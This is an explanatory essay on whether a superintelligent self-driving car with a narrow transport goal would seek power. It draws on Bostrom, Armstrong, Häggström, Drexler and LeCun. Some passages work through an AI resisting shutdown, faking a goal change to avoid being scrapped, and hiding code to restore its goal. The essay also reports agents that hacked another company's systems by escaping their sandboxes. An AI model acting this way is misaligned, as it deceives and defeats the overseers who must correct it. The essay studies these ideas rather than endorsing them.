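# Would a superintelligent self-driving car seek control of the world? High capability and narrow goals

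## The thought experiment and the ideas it uses

The superintelligent self-driving car is a thought experiment about the goals of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). It supposes a car whose software is far more intelligent than any person but was built only for transport. The question is whether this narrow purpose would keep the car harmless, or whether it would try to gain resources, influence or protection from interference that nobody meant it to have. Researchers in AI safety, the field that studies how AI systems might cause serious harm and how to prevent it, have written about the general form of this question since the late 2000s.

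A car that only wants to drive seems to have no reason to want control of the world. People who seek power tend to enjoy having it or to fear what would happen to them without it, and no engineer has put either feeling into a car. There is good sense in this intuition. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012), the philosophy paper from which the debate takes much of its vocabulary, begins by warning against reading human motives into machines, since an artificial mind need not care at all about reputation, rivals or bodily injury. *Scientific American*, in *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?*, calls the Hollywood theory of spontaneously evil machines "just silly". Anyone who thinks the car would seek control therefore has to explain why, without simply assuming that powerful minds like power.

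Several thought experiments in the literature resemble the one about the car. Bostrom imagines an AI whose only goal is to count the grains of sand on Boracay, a Philippine island. Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, imagined an agent tasked with proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture in mathematics. As *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019) retells it, that agent might rationally turn the planet, including its people, into computing resources. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) includes an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which an agent has to fetch coffee and cannot do so if it ceases to exist. Each thought experiment keeps a dull goal fixed while increasing the agent's intelligence, to see whether anything alarming follows. The car has the advantage that driving is a real job that engineers already describe in exact terms.

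### Agents, rewards and goals

*Intelligent Agents* (Tinelli and Russell, 2018) defines an agent, in the standard textbook sense, as a system that perceives its surroundings through sensors and acts on them through effectors. A self-driving car fits this definition because it has cameras to perceive with and steering, brakes and a motor to act with. A rational agent acts to maximise some measure of performance. In their lecture slides, Weld and Fox give the example of an automated taxi driver, whose measure is a safe, fast, legal and comfortable trip, and maximum profits. The goal of "transport" therefore covers five aims, and some of them conflict, since the fastest trip is seldom the safest.

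The car doesn't need feelings for any of this. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes the classical account, in which an agent is rational if it acts *as though* it had beliefs and preferences and chose whatever best satisfies those preferences on average. Real systems only approximate this. Saying that the car "wants" to reach the station is shorthand for a pattern in its behaviour. If one road is blocked, the car takes another, because its choice of road depends on which roads lead to the station.

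Engineers can produce such behaviour by training. They write a reward function, a rule that scores the learning system's behaviour, and adjust the system to raise its scores. In an example from Rose-Hulman lecture slides (2020), each step subtracts 0.04 from the score and the run ends with either +1 or −1. If the car is scored the same way, with +1 for arriving and −1 for crashing, a ten-step route to the station scores 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 and a twenty-step route scores 0.2, so training favours the short one. Through training, the system learns a policy, a mapping from situations to actions, such as braking at a red light or pulling out when the gap is wide enough. The car runs this policy on the road, whereas the reward function is part of the training process.

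An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal only because it helps with a final goal. For the car, the passenger's arrival might be a final goal and a full battery an instrumental one. *Orthogonality*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, the online companion to a book on the dangers of superintelligence, illustrates the difference with two people who learn carpentry, one because they need a table and the other because they enjoy the work. Both do the same things until the table is finished, but then the one who needed it would have no more reason to pick up a saw.

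Power can be a goal in either of these ways. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* defines power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. Money is a form of it, and a person in physical restraints has very little. On this definition, an action "seeks power" if it leads to states in which the agent has more of that ability, whether or not the agent wants to dominate anyone.

Let T be the amount of transport the car achieves and P the amount of power it holds. A car that values only transport ranks its possible actions by the expected value of T. A car that also valued power for its own sake would rank them by the expected value of T + wP, where w is a positive weight, and would take control even when doing so did nothing for transport. The car that values only transport would still prefer to commandeer the city's traffic signals if that raised T, for the same reason that it prefers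 a full battery. It has no reason to take control if doing so would leave T unchanged, or lower it by provoking the authorities.

The intuition that a car "only wants to drive" amounts to the claim that w is zero, which everyone in the debate can accept. They disagree about how often more P brings more T. Bostrom makes a similar point about survival. Even if a designer builds an agent that places no final value on its own existence, the agent would still, under a fairly wide range of conditions, have reason to stay in existence to finish what it does value. He compares such goals to filing a tax return, which hardly anyone has an inner urge to do but people do anyway to avoid trouble.

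*Seeking control* here means acting to gain resources or influence, or to prevent interference, beyond what the designers of the task intended. Some gathering of resources is part of the job, so a car that drives to the depot to recharge is not seeking control. It would be seeking control if it disabled the operator's remote stop, even if it did so only to arrive on time.

### Two theses about goals

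Bostrom's paper makes two claims that much later work relies on. The first, the orthogonality thesis, is that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. "Intelligence" here means skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to achieve ends. On this view, a brilliant planner could in principle devote all its ability to bus timetables. The next section discusses whether the thesis is true.

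Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals share some instrumental goals, such as staying operational and gaining resources, because these help with almost any aim. *Instrumental Convergence*, from If Anyone Builds It, compares such agents to drivers, who have many destinations but almost all need to stop for fuel.

The claim is a generalisation that allows exceptions. Bostrom writes of "many" agents and a "wide range" of goals and situations, not all of them. The philosopher Tarsney (2025) defines convergence more exactly in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*. His definition assumes that an agent's final goals are drawn at random, with no bias towards any particular outcome, to represent complete ignorance of what the agent is after. A goal is convergent, in the basic sense, if an instrumentally rational agent with such goals would be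 more likely than not to pursue it. We do know what the car is after, because the thought experiment stipulates that its goal is transport. Convergence therefore supplies at most a starting presumption about the car, which the details of the transport goal could strengthen or overturn. Tarsney also reports that other philosophers, including Gallow and Thorstad, doubt that anyone has shown power to be a convergent goal at all.

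### Three cars under one name

"Superintelligent self-driving car" can describe at least three machines, and much of the disagreement comes from people picturing different ones.

The *specialist car* has a narrow skill. It drives better than any human being and can do nothing else. Its model of the world includes lanes, vehicles, pedestrians and weather, but not the company that owns it, the electricity market, or the procedure a technician uses to shut it down.

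The *one-trip car* is generally intelligent. It could write software, negotiate a contract or explain the tax code, but its final goal is to bring one passenger to one station. If the passenger's arrival scores 1 and any other outcome scores 0, the car can never score more than 1. This goal is bounded, meaning that a limited achievement fully satisfies it.

The *open-ended car* has the same general intelligence, but its final goal is to provide as much transport as possible. Its score might be the total passenger-kilometres it ever provides, which has no ceiling, so another trip would always raise the score.

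The intuition is strong because almost all the machines people have experience with are specialists. Computers have long beaten people at arithmetic and chess without trying to acquire more resources. Wilks (2019), in a Gresham College lecture that is otherwise critical of Bostrom, explains that Bostrom's definition of superintelligence has to mention performance across "many" cognitive domains because a chess program would otherwise count as superintelligent.

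Such machines have been harmless, but this is weaker evidence that narrow goals are safe than it seems. A chess program has a narrow goal and also narrow competence, since its model of the world consists of squares and pieces. Either would explain why it leaves the electricity supply alone, and because every ordinary chess program has both, we can't tell which is responsible. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) separates them with a hypothetical chess computer whose only purpose is to win, but which would still have a reason not to want anyone to turn it off during the game. Unlike an ordinary chess program, this computer has to know that it has an off switch and what the switch would do to its position.

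A superintelligence is a system that far exceeds the best humans across nearly all cognitive tasks, so a superintelligent car would outperform people at law, engineering and persuasion as well as driving. Only the one-trip car and the open-ended car fit this description; the specialist does not. Since both can do much more than drive, the remaining reassurance is that they only care about driving. People can easily find this claim credible because it sounds like "it can only drive". A machine that only cares about driving might still leave the world alone, but that needs its own argument, and the good behaviour of satnavs and calculators does not provide one.

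### What orthogonality leaves open

Both sides of this dispute can cite the orthogonality thesis, which implies that a superintelligence could care only about transport. Someone inclined to be reassured can conclude that great intelligence need not bring grand ambitions, while someone inclined to worry can conclude that the car might not care about human welfare. Both conclusions are about the car's final goal, and neither tells us how the car would behave.

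Two open-ended cars could have equal intelligence and exactly the same goal, yet one might wait at the depot for its next passenger while the other quietly buys up road-building firms. Orthogonality is compatible with both, because it concerns which goals can be combined with which levels of intelligence, and the cars are alike in both. The difference in their behavior must come from their circumstances or their beliefs: what each could gain by acting, what it would risk, and whether anyone could stop it.

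The claim that high intelligence can serve a narrow goal is therefore separate from the claim that a narrow goal gives a system no reason to seek control. A person can accept the first and reject the second without contradiction, as Bostrom does. His orthogonality thesis implies only that a superintelligence could value nothing but the decimals of pi, and he needs instrumental convergence to conclude that such a machine might infringe on human interests. Orthogonality has a similarly limited role in Tarsney's account of the wider case for catastrophic risk, where it rules out the assumption that a very intelligent system must have good goals or an aversion to power. The case still requires a default tendency to seek power, some difficulty in training that tendency away, and a system capable enough that its success would be a disaster.

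### Four questions that decide the matter

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* holds that power is useful for almost any task, but grants that some goals are more likely than others to lead to power-seeking. Of the two general machines, the one-trip car looks much safer because its job has an end. However, an essay on the site of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with risks from powerful technology, considers a machine whose task is to fill one cauldron with water. If its program maximises the probability of success, there is still room for improvement at 99.9 per cent certainty.

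The written objective may not match what its designers meant. A superintelligent car could maximise profits in ways that no taxi company has had to forbid, even though the five items in Weld and Fox's taxi measure seem a sensible summary of good driving. According to *Scientific American*, the real danger is machines that become extremely good at achieving something other than what people want. Another page from the Future of Life Institute (2017) uses a future self-driving car to illustrate how easily a machine can misunderstand a request.

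The thought experiment stipulates that the car pursues transport, but a manufacturer cannot guarantee that training will produce that goal. Bostrom concedes in a footnote that although his thesis holds that nearly every pairing of goal and intelligence is logically possible, it does not imply that any of them would be easy to build. If Anyone Builds It likewise treats the difficulty of instilling a given goal as a separate matter, and adds that any method of growing AIs will make some preferences easier to instil than others. A reward function scores the car's behaviour during training, so the car could earn excellent scores while pursuing a different goal that coincided with transport on the training routes.

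*The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* notes that for many years nobody could tell whether real systems would behave as the theory predicts. That has changed now that developers connect large language models, the systems behind modern chatbots, to tools and give them multi-step tasks. Today's driving software resembles the specialist, so it is evidence about that car. Today's general-purpose agents are much less capable than the one-trip and open-ended cars but closer to them in kind, so they are evidence about those two.

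## Whether great intelligence can serve a narrow goal

According to the orthogonality thesis, a car could be intelligent enough to reorganise a continent's economy and still care only about moving passengers. This may sound like a contradiction, because people value transport for getting them to work, to hospital or to their friends. One might expect a car that understood this to see that journeys have little worth in themselves and eventually find its own goal pointless, but under the thesis, intelligence need not have this effect.

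### Bostrom's thesis and its exceptions

Bostrom pictures a graph with intelligence on one axis and final goals on the other, and argues that more or less every point on it is a possible agent. He says "more or less" because there are some exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory to hold a very complicated goal, and a mind that can rewrite itself and urgently wants to be stupid will probably not stay intelligent for long. Neither exception affects the car, because "provide as much transport as possible" is a short instruction that does not mention the car's own intelligence.

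An opponent might argue that a superintelligent car would come to believe that other things matter more than transport, and that this belief would move it to act differently. The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume would have rejected the last step, because he thought that beliefs cannot motivate anyone without some desire. A driver who believes that the bridge ahead has collapsed will brake because she also wants to live.

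Philosophers still argue about Hume's theory, but Bostrom holds that his own thesis could be true even if Hume's theory is false, in any of three ways. The car's standing desire for transport might be strong enough to override any motives its beliefs produced. The car might be highly intelligent without having the beliefs that would produce those motives. Or it might be built so differently from a human mind that nothing in it corresponds to a human belief or desire, while it still steered events towards more transport.

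Bostrom also distinguishes intelligence from rationality in the richer sense some philosophers use. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pain normally, except that he is indifferent to pain on any future Tuesday. He would choose agony on Tuesday over a slight ache on Wednesday. Parfit thought this preference irrational, and perhaps it is, but the man could still be very good at scheduling all his suffering for Tuesdays. Similarly, someone who calls the car irrational for caring only about transport may be right, but the car would still plan just as well.

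### From possible minds to machines people could build

In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong defends a narrower version of the thesis at greater length. He writes that the thesis is false if taken literally, since an agent can have the goal of becoming less efficient. He therefore excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence and goals so complex that an agent would need, say, twenty years to check what it wanted. He argues in three steps that the thesis holds for all other goals.

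Armstrong begins with purely theoretical agents such as AIXI, a mathematical definition of an ideal agent that maximises whatever reward signal it is given, including one for transport. No computer could run AIXI, so Armstrong imagines having such an agent design a machine that could exist in our universe and would pursue the same goal. Anyone who says that no highly capable transport machine can exist must also say that this designer would fail, and that a human society would fail even with a million years, huge resources and every incentive to succeed. Armstrong accepts that these claims follow from the denial, so they aren't independent evidence for the thesis. But they make the denial look very bold for a goal as ordinary as transport.

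Some designs for machines about as capable as a person contain an explicit utility function, a rule that gives every outcome a number. An engineer can simply swap one goal for another in these designs. For other designs, Armstrong uses the analogy of employment. A logistics manager may not care about freight but still apply great intelligence to it in return for a salary. He suggests combining employer and employee in a single program, where one part measures progress towards the goal and gives an internal reward, and the other plans how to earn it. In the car, the measuring part could be quite simple, since it only has to count passenger-kilometres.

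Armstrong thinks the thesis is most vulnerable at the last step, superhuman machines, because the process that produces them might not be able to reach every goal. One possibility is convergence, in which every superintelligence people design ends up with one of a few goals. He replies that engineers who wanted a transport machine would do everything they could to prevent this, and convergence would require them to fail every time. He then imagines an oracle, a superintelligent system that accurately answers questions about the world. If someone connected it to a modest transport planner, the planner could query it to find which of its options would produce the most transport, then take that option. Together they would form a superintelligent agent with a narrow goal. Anyone who thinks the car is impossible must therefore think the oracle is impossible too, even though any superintelligence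 must be able to predict the results of its own actions.

Armstrong admits that his reasoning works less well against the milder claim that highly intelligent minds cannot have some large categories of goals. He also says that it makes the thesis more likely for machines people could build, but does not prove it. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a critical essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that writers on AI risk switch between the modest claim that great intelligence can in theory be combined with any goal and a bolder one, and so overstate the chance of hostile AI.

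### Computing which policy yields the most transport

Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an entry on the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's reference site, reaches a similar conclusion with a shorter argument. If aliens credibly offered us a million dollars for every paperclip we made, we would have no special intellectual difficulty in working out how to make a great many. We would estimate how many paperclips different policies would produce and search for one that produced many. An agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake could do the same.

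Let T(π) be the amount of transport the car expects from policy π. If it expects 200 passenger-kilometres this evening from waiting at the depot and 900 from driving to the stadium as the match ends, it drives to the stadium. Both figures are predictions about the world, and the car can get them right without considering whether anyone *ought* to travel. A fleet manager whose pay depended on distance would make the same calculation. Learning more about the world would improve the car's estimates of T, but the procedure doesn't require it to ask whether T is worth having.

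The same reasoning answers the suspicion that such a car would be too single-minded to be highly intelligent. The car would have no curiosity about electromagnetism, but it would study the subject if better motors meant more transport. Arbital points out that anyone who expects the car to neglect physics and provide less transport as a result is claiming to know a better transport policy than the car does.

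The entry distinguishes a weak and a strong form of the thesis. In the weak form, every computationally manageable goal has at least one possible agent that pursues it. This excludes contradictory goals, such as making the number of apples on a table both even and odd. In the strong form, the agent also need be no more complicated, twisted or inefficient than the goal itself requires. The strong form would be false if the car could keep wanting transport only because a blind spot stopped it from noticing how pointless transport was. A superintelligence that worked on transport for a fee would not need the blind spot and could outthink the car.

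The argument from T(π) makes the weak form hard to deny, but the evidence for the strong form is thinner. Arbital cites mathematical designs for agents that examine and rewrite themselves while keeping any goal one chooses, but as of early 2017 the latest of these needed computing time that grew roughly doubly exponentially with the size of the statements they considered. It also reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gives significant probability to the idea that only some manageable goals can remain stable in powerful systems that reflect on themselves. One reason might be that engineers can properly supervise only goals defined directly on a system's sensor data. In that case, a car might be able to keep a stable goal about its odometer reading but not one about whether its passengers reached their destination.

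*Emergent morality in AI weakens the Orthogonality Thesis*, a reply to a 2025 statement of the case by Yudkowsky and colleagues, argues that pursuing any goal requires an ordering of values, so some moral reasoning emerges along the way. The essay concedes that the final goal can remain fixed. It suggests, explicitly as speculation, that a machine with many different moral problems to work through might be slower to take radical action, but a car with one goal would have fewer such problems than most machines.

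### Could the car reconsider its goal?

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, base an objection on the fact that people sometimes reconsider what they live for. The usual argument that AI threatens human existence has two premises: the orthogonality thesis, and the claim that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would escape human control. Müller and Cannon accept both premises, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. A machine needs *general* intelligence, which is like ours but greater, to escape control. The orthogonality thesis concerns *instrumental* intelligence, the ability to find means to a given end. If the word changes meaning between the premises, the conclusion does not follow.

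Müller and Cannon think the argument fails even if "intelligence" keeps one meaning throughout. A generally intelligent car could reflect on transport and revise its goal, just as a person raised to count grains of sand could think it over and stop. A car with purely instrumental intelligence would resemble AlphaZero, the superhuman game-playing program, which has no information about anything outside its board game and no evident way to go beyond it. They accept that instrumental AI could still do very significant damage if it were badly designed or used.

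Müller and Cannon consider four ways of defending orthogonality for general intelligence and think all four conflict with what humans plainly do. Häggström (2021) examines the four defenses one by one in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*.

- *Intelligent agents cannot reflect on their goals.* Häggström gives this up immediately, because a superintelligence by definition outperforms people in ethical reasoning as well. The car could write an excellent essay on the emptiness of a life spent driving.
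- *They can reflect but would not.* He leaves this open. The car would think constantly about its instrumental goals, such as whether to run on rails or tyres, but how often it examined its final goal might depend on its design.
- *They would reflect but never revise.* He thinks this nearly right. Revisions would be rare and would mostly occur in special strategic situations.
- *They would revise but not act on the revision.* He rejects this, since in AI theory a system's goal is whatever it acts to achieve. A car that "converted" to conservation and went on ferrying passengers would not have changed its goal.

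His defence depends mainly on his reason for thinking revisions would be rare. The car needs some standard to compare transport with, say, preserving ecosystems, and its only standard while deliberating is transport. If it expects to provide 10 million passenger-kilometres by keeping its goal and 2 million by switching, it keeps its goal. Arbital makes the same point with Gandhi, who would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people, because he can foresee that he would then commit murders.

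The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a superintelligence could not rise above such a narrow goal. Häggström answered that a machine that did so would never have had that goal. Its real goal would have been to make paperclips until something worthier turned up. He later admitted that this answer is somewhat circular, since it assumes that fixed final goals are possible. The admission matters for the car because a manufacturer could build one whose goal is "transport, until something better comes along" and mistake it for one whose goal is simply transport, since the two could drive identically for years.

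Müller and Cannon also ask why a Go-playing superintelligence could realise that it cannot win once someone turns it off, yet never realise that killing everyone has negative utility. Häggström distinguishes the ability to consider a statement from the ability to conclude that it is true. A more intelligent agent is less likely to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese, because the statement is false. If "negative utility" means fewer wins at Go, then killing everyone has no negative utility as long as the number of wins stays the same. If it means less pleasure and more suffering, the machine can agree with the statement and still not be motivated by it.

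He therefore thinks the risk argument needs only one kind of intelligence, because skill at achieving goals explains everything the dangerous machine does. That seems right for the one-trip car and the open-ended car, but the comparison with AlphaZero fits only the specialist car.

### Knowing what is right and caring about it

Häggström says his reply would fail if objective moral truths existed, any sufficiently intelligent agent could learn them, and knowing them compelled the agent to act on them. He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". If it held, the car would abandon its transport goal whenever that goal conflicted with morality. He is sceptical of the combination but does not rule it out.

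Many specialists accept some of its premises. Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, cites a 2020 survey in which about 65 per cent of philosophers who work on the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards objective moral truths. About 41 per cent accepted or leaned towards internalism, the view that a sincere moral judgement necessarily brings some motivation.

Dung argues that even a strong form of internalism would not make the car moral. His test case is the amoralist, someone who understands moral theory perfectly but feels no inclination to follow it. Internalists usually accept that such people exist, but deny that an amoralist who says "I ought to keep my promise" is making a genuine moral judgement. Similarly, if the car explained flawlessly why it is wrong to run people over and then ran someone over to save a minute, internalists could say that it had never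 sincerely judged the act wrong, but this would not make the car any safer for pedestrians. Häggström's version requires moral knowledge to *compel* action. Dung's argument shows that the internalism philosophers usually defend does not imply this stronger claim.

The philosopher Peter Railton suggests that learning to respond to the moral features of a situation and learning to respond to its other features may depend on each other, so that removing the first would damage general intelligence. His evidence includes the cognitive deficits of psychopaths. Dung replies that this concerns moral ability, which an agent can have without the motive to use it.

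Dung's positive evidence comes from reinforcement learning, which means training with a reward function. Engineers can train systems to excel at earning almost any reward, including trivial ones such as a video-game score. But skill at a game is narrow, and Dung leaves open whether just any reward could also produce the broad abilities of a superintelligence. A system rewarded only for transport might never become superintelligent.

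### When changing its goal would serve the goal

Häggström's special situations arise when other agents react to what the car wants. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) gives three conditions that would account for most of these cases. The agent must expect that adopting a new goal will better serve its old one, it must care how others treat it, and others must be able to see at least part of its goal.

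Suppose the open-ended car would provide 10 million passenger-kilometres if it stayed in service, but there is a 60 per cent chance that its nervous operators will scrap it tomorrow. Its expected total is 4 million. It could rewrite itself, in a way the operators can check, to care as much about their wishes as about transport. If this cut the chance of scrapping to 5 per cent and reduced the car's lifetime output to 8 million, the expected total would be 0.95 × 8 million = 7.6 million. A car that cared only about transport would therefore choose to give the operators' wishes equal weight.

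If the car could fake the change, it would expect even more, or 0.95 × 10 = 9.5 million. Miller and colleagues recognise this incentive and expect other agents to demand evidence that is hard to fake. They also imagine an agent that actually changes its goal but first hides a program to change it back later.

Whether the car would keep its narrow goal therefore depends largely on how powerful the agents around it are. Miller and colleagues think an agent far more powerful than everyone around it would have no need to change its goal. An agent with a few strong rivals would adjust its goal somewhat. One among many equals, all struggling to survive, might give up almost everything it originally wanted in order to influence the others. These cases contradict the claim that any goal can go with any level of intelligence in *every* environment, but not the claim that each pairing is possible in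 some environment. Miller and colleagues call the first claim strong orthogonality, though Arbital uses that term differently.

### Would a car that gave up transport be safer?

None of the arguments above gives a reason to expect that a car which found transport pointless would park and switch itself off. It could adopt another goal instead, and that change would make it safe only if the new goal were safe.

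Even a machine that converted to the true morality might not spare us. Häggström recalls a passage in Bostrom's later book *Superintelligence* that supposes the true morality requires as much pleasure as possible. A machine that followed it would have reason to convert all available matter, including us, into whatever produces pleasure most efficiently. As a compromise, Bostrom proposed setting aside the Milky Way for us.

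*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, a recent forum essay, predicts a different change. It accepts that a brilliant paperclip maximiser is logically possible but doubts that such a goal would survive long periods of self-improvement and competition. A mind has to keep translating an everyday concept like "paperclip" into new terms as its understanding of physics changes, and this takes effort that a rival could put to better use. A car would have the same trouble with "passenger" and "journey". The essay predicts that agents that value greater intelligence for its own sake will win, and it does not present this as reassuring for humans.

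The essay's case is theoretical, and it lists findings that would count against it, such as increasingly capable models that preserve their training targets through large changes in how they understand the world. It also concedes that a machine with a silly goal might take over before competition eliminated it. A commenter doubts that competition favours great intelligence, since ants have done extremely well without it. On Arbital, Christiano says he thinks most of the plausible ways for orthogonality to fail would be bad news. One of his examples is that systems which simply want to reproduce and extend their influence might have a fundamental advantage.

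A manufacturer that gave the car a stable transport goal would at least know what the car was trying to do. Bostrom lists this knowledge as one way to predict how a superintelligence would behave. If the car replaced that goal with one of its own, the manufacturer would lose this knowledge, but the car would still be as intelligent as before.

### From possible to likely

Even if a superintelligent car with a narrow goal is possible, people may never build one. *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020) is an interview with Garfinkel, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He accepts the orthogonality thesis in principle but objects to the picture that often accompanies it, in which engineers first create a superintelligence and then look for a goal to give it.

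Garfinkel argues that in practice, goals and capabilities develop together. The metal strip in a thermostat both makes the device act as if it were trying to keep the temperature steady and enables it to do so. A learning system starts out behaving more or less at random, and feedback gradually makes it both more purposeful and more competent. His main example is a house-cleaning robot whose only reward is for removing dust. It would rip open the sofa cushions to get at the dust inside and throw away dusty valuables. Its makers would see this in simulation long before the robot became superintelligent, and they could not sell a useful cleaner until they found a better way to convey what they wanted. A car rewarded only for short journey times would presumably drive on the pavement, and no company would release it.

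Garfinkel distrusts predictions drawn from the range of possible designs. He notes that most possible ways of building a car do not include a working steering wheel that the driver can reach. We don't expect to see such cars for sale, because carmakers are trying to make something drivable. So even if most conceivable superintelligent cars had alarming goals, that would not mean a real one probably would.

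His interviewer, Howie Lempel, asked whether this reassurance depends on the robot's job being narrow. Garfinkel thought not, since he sees generality as a matter of degree, but he accepted that mistakes are harder to spot in some jobs than in others. He describes an "unhappy valley" in which engineers know enough to make a system behave sensibly but too little to notice that its goal is slightly wrong. His example is an AI that plans cities, where the harm from a bad plan may be hard to see. He also grants that somebody might deliberately build a system with a destructive goal. The one-trip car resembles the cleaning robot, since a passenger can tell whether she has reached the station and what the car did on the way. The open-ended car would have a job much more like the city planner's if it came to arrange transport for a whole region.

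## The case that the car would not seek control

Garfinkel's reassurance is about the cars that companies would sell. Other writers go further and argue that even a very capable transport system would have no reason to gather resources or resist interference. Some argue from biology, others from how engineers build software, what it means to have a goal, or how little a driving system can do besides drive. These arguments don't all apply to the same kind of car.

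### Intelligence without an urge to dominate

Yann LeCun is probably the best-known defender of this view. He, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio won the 2018 Turing Award, computer science's nearest equivalent to a Nobel Prize, for their work on the neural networks behind today's AI. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) describes him as the only one of the three who is not deeply concerned about AI's risks.

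LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador make this argument in Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019). Like Bostrom, they treat intelligence as a means to goals that come from elsewhere. Animals got their goals from natural selection, which built the drive to survive and reproduce into even the simplest nervous systems. The car's software did not evolve this way, so it would have no survival instinct unless an engineer gave it one.

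Zador and LeCun think people fear that an intelligent machine would seek control because humans are primates. Intelligence helped our ancestors gain rank and so reproduce, and we now expect intelligent beings to be ambitious. They compare intelligence to horns, which an animal can use to dominate others but which don't make it want to. They suggest that a species descended from elephants might associate intelligence with cooperation. Female Asian elephants live in close groups without clear hierarchies, whereas males often fight for dominance because only the strongest can mate. This comparison between the sexes is stronger evidence than most, since they presumably don't differ much in intelligence.

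The psychologist Steven Pinker makes the same argument in a passage quoted in *Fear our new robot overlords* (2016), writing that stories of AI takeover project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. LeCun repeated the point in TIME's interview *Yann LeCun*, saying that orangutans are smart, are not a social species and have no desire to dominate anybody. His article with Zador is more careful and mentions that male orangutans occasionally fight over females. This exception barely weakens the argument, because a car does not compete for mates.

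All this is a good reason to expect w, the weight a car puts on power for its own sake, to be zero in all three cars. But the one-trip car and the open-ended car could still want power as a means to transport. Stuart Russell has made this objection to LeCun directly.

LeCun's answer to the practical worry comes from engineering and has little to do with evolution. He told TIME that designers should hard-wire certain objectives into a system so that it cannot produce an output that violates them while it carries out a task. For the car, one of these might be that the operator's remote stop always works. He thinks choosing such objectives is somewhat like writing laws for people, and easier than critics suppose. He also compares AI to air travel, where nobody sent a thousand people across the Atlantic in an untested jet, and airliners became safe through decades of careful work.

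TIME's editors added a note that thousands of passengers died during this process of trial and error. Engineers could still learn from each crash, because they could ground the other aircraft. The comparison suits the specialist car, whose failures would be collisions. For the two general cars, it assumes that people could still ground the fleet after the first serious failure, which is part of the dispute. LeCun himself says that nobody yet has a good design for a superintelligent system, so his guardrails are an untested proposal for such a car.

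LeCun has not changed his mind since. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face without human direction. Forlini reports that LeCun has "zero concerns" about this and similar incidents, which he considers entirely preventable. He says the agents did exactly what people had asked of them, and he blames the leaky design of the sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them. If he is right, the agents had no urge to dominate anyone, as he would predict, but lacking that urge did not stop them from breaking into another company's systems during an assigned task. For the one-trip car and the open-ended car, LeCun's case therefore depends much more on guardrails and sandboxes than on his comparison with orangutans.

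### Dividing transport into services

LeCun still pictures a single system with a set of objectives. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) questions whether superintelligence has to take that form. He observes that writers on the subject usually imagine a mind-like rational agent that steers the world towards what it prefers, whereas AI developers mostly produce systems that perform tasks. His alternative, Comprehensive AI Services, is a collection of systems that can together perform any task at a superintelligent level, including developing new services, although no single system has to be able to perform every task.

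Self-driving cars are among his examples. A car that talks to its passengers would have separate components for vision, planning, recognising speech and working out what the speech means. It also would not learn from its own driving, as a human does. The manufacturer decides what the car learns. It pools the experience of the whole fleet, trains new software centrally, tests it and sends it to every car. If a single car would meet a rare hazard about once in 10,000 days, a fleet of 10,000 would meet it about once a day, and the engineers could then correct the software in all of them.

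Drexler does not design a transport company, but his general account of service tasks suggests what one might look like.

| Service | What it works from | When its task ends |
|---|---|---|
| Booking | The passenger's spoken request | The passenger confirms a destination |
| Routing | A map, traffic reports and the destination | It returns a route |
| Driving | The route and the car's sensors | The passenger gets out |
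| Charging and repair | Battery levels, fault reports and a fixed budget | The car is ready for its next trip |
| Monitoring | Records of finished trips | Human managers receive the day's report |
| Development | Pooled driving data and a list of faults | The new software passes its tests or the budget runs out |

Any of these services could be superintelligent. The routing service might understand traffic better than any city planner, but its task would end when it returned a route. Even if buying the company that runs the toll bridge would speed up traffic next year, that would be irrelevant to the routing service, because next year's traffic doesn't affect how well it does tonight's task. Drexler adds that developers can train a system to avoid such planning, which wastes resources that could go into the task. Human managers would decide whether to buy more cars or expand into another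 city. They might track the total amount of transport, T, in the accounts, but no service in the table would choose its actions to raise T.

Drexler uses the orthogonality thesis to limit the scope of instrumental convergence. He reads Bostrom's claim about shared instrumental goals as applying only to final goals of indefinite scope and duration. If any level of intelligence can serve any goal, a superintelligence can serve a goal that ends when the passenger gets out. His own example is Google's translation system, which has no goal beyond translating the sentence it is given, however much intelligence goes into the translation. The same example shows that a system with a narrow task can have broad knowledge. Good translation requires knowledge of sport, technical subjects and human motives, but the system outputs only text.

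Drexler accepts that a company run in this way would still tend to stay in business, protect its software and acquire money, much as Bostrom predicts for a single agent. He calls such tendencies tropisms, a biological term for movements like a plant's growth towards light. Self-driving cars generally avoid destroying themselves, and software survives by being useful enough that nobody scraps it. These pressures can shape a whole economy without any AI system in it planning to control the world.

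Drexler argues that superintelligent systems that answer questions would find it harder to collude if there were more of them and they differed more in their knowledge and roles. The transport company could make collusion among its services harder by having several routing systems propose routes and several others criticise them. If none of them kept any memory from one request to the next, they would have little chance to agree on a plan, and a single honest critic could expose a bad route.

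If people can get all the transport they want from services like these, nobody needs to build either of the general-purpose cars. Like the specialist car, each service would have a narrow task, though its knowledge might be broader. The argument also extends to the one-trip car, whose goal ends at the station. It doesn't cover the open-ended car, because "as much transport as possible" has no limit in scope or duration. Drexler gives reasons not to build such a car, but doesn't give any reason to trust one if somebody builds it.

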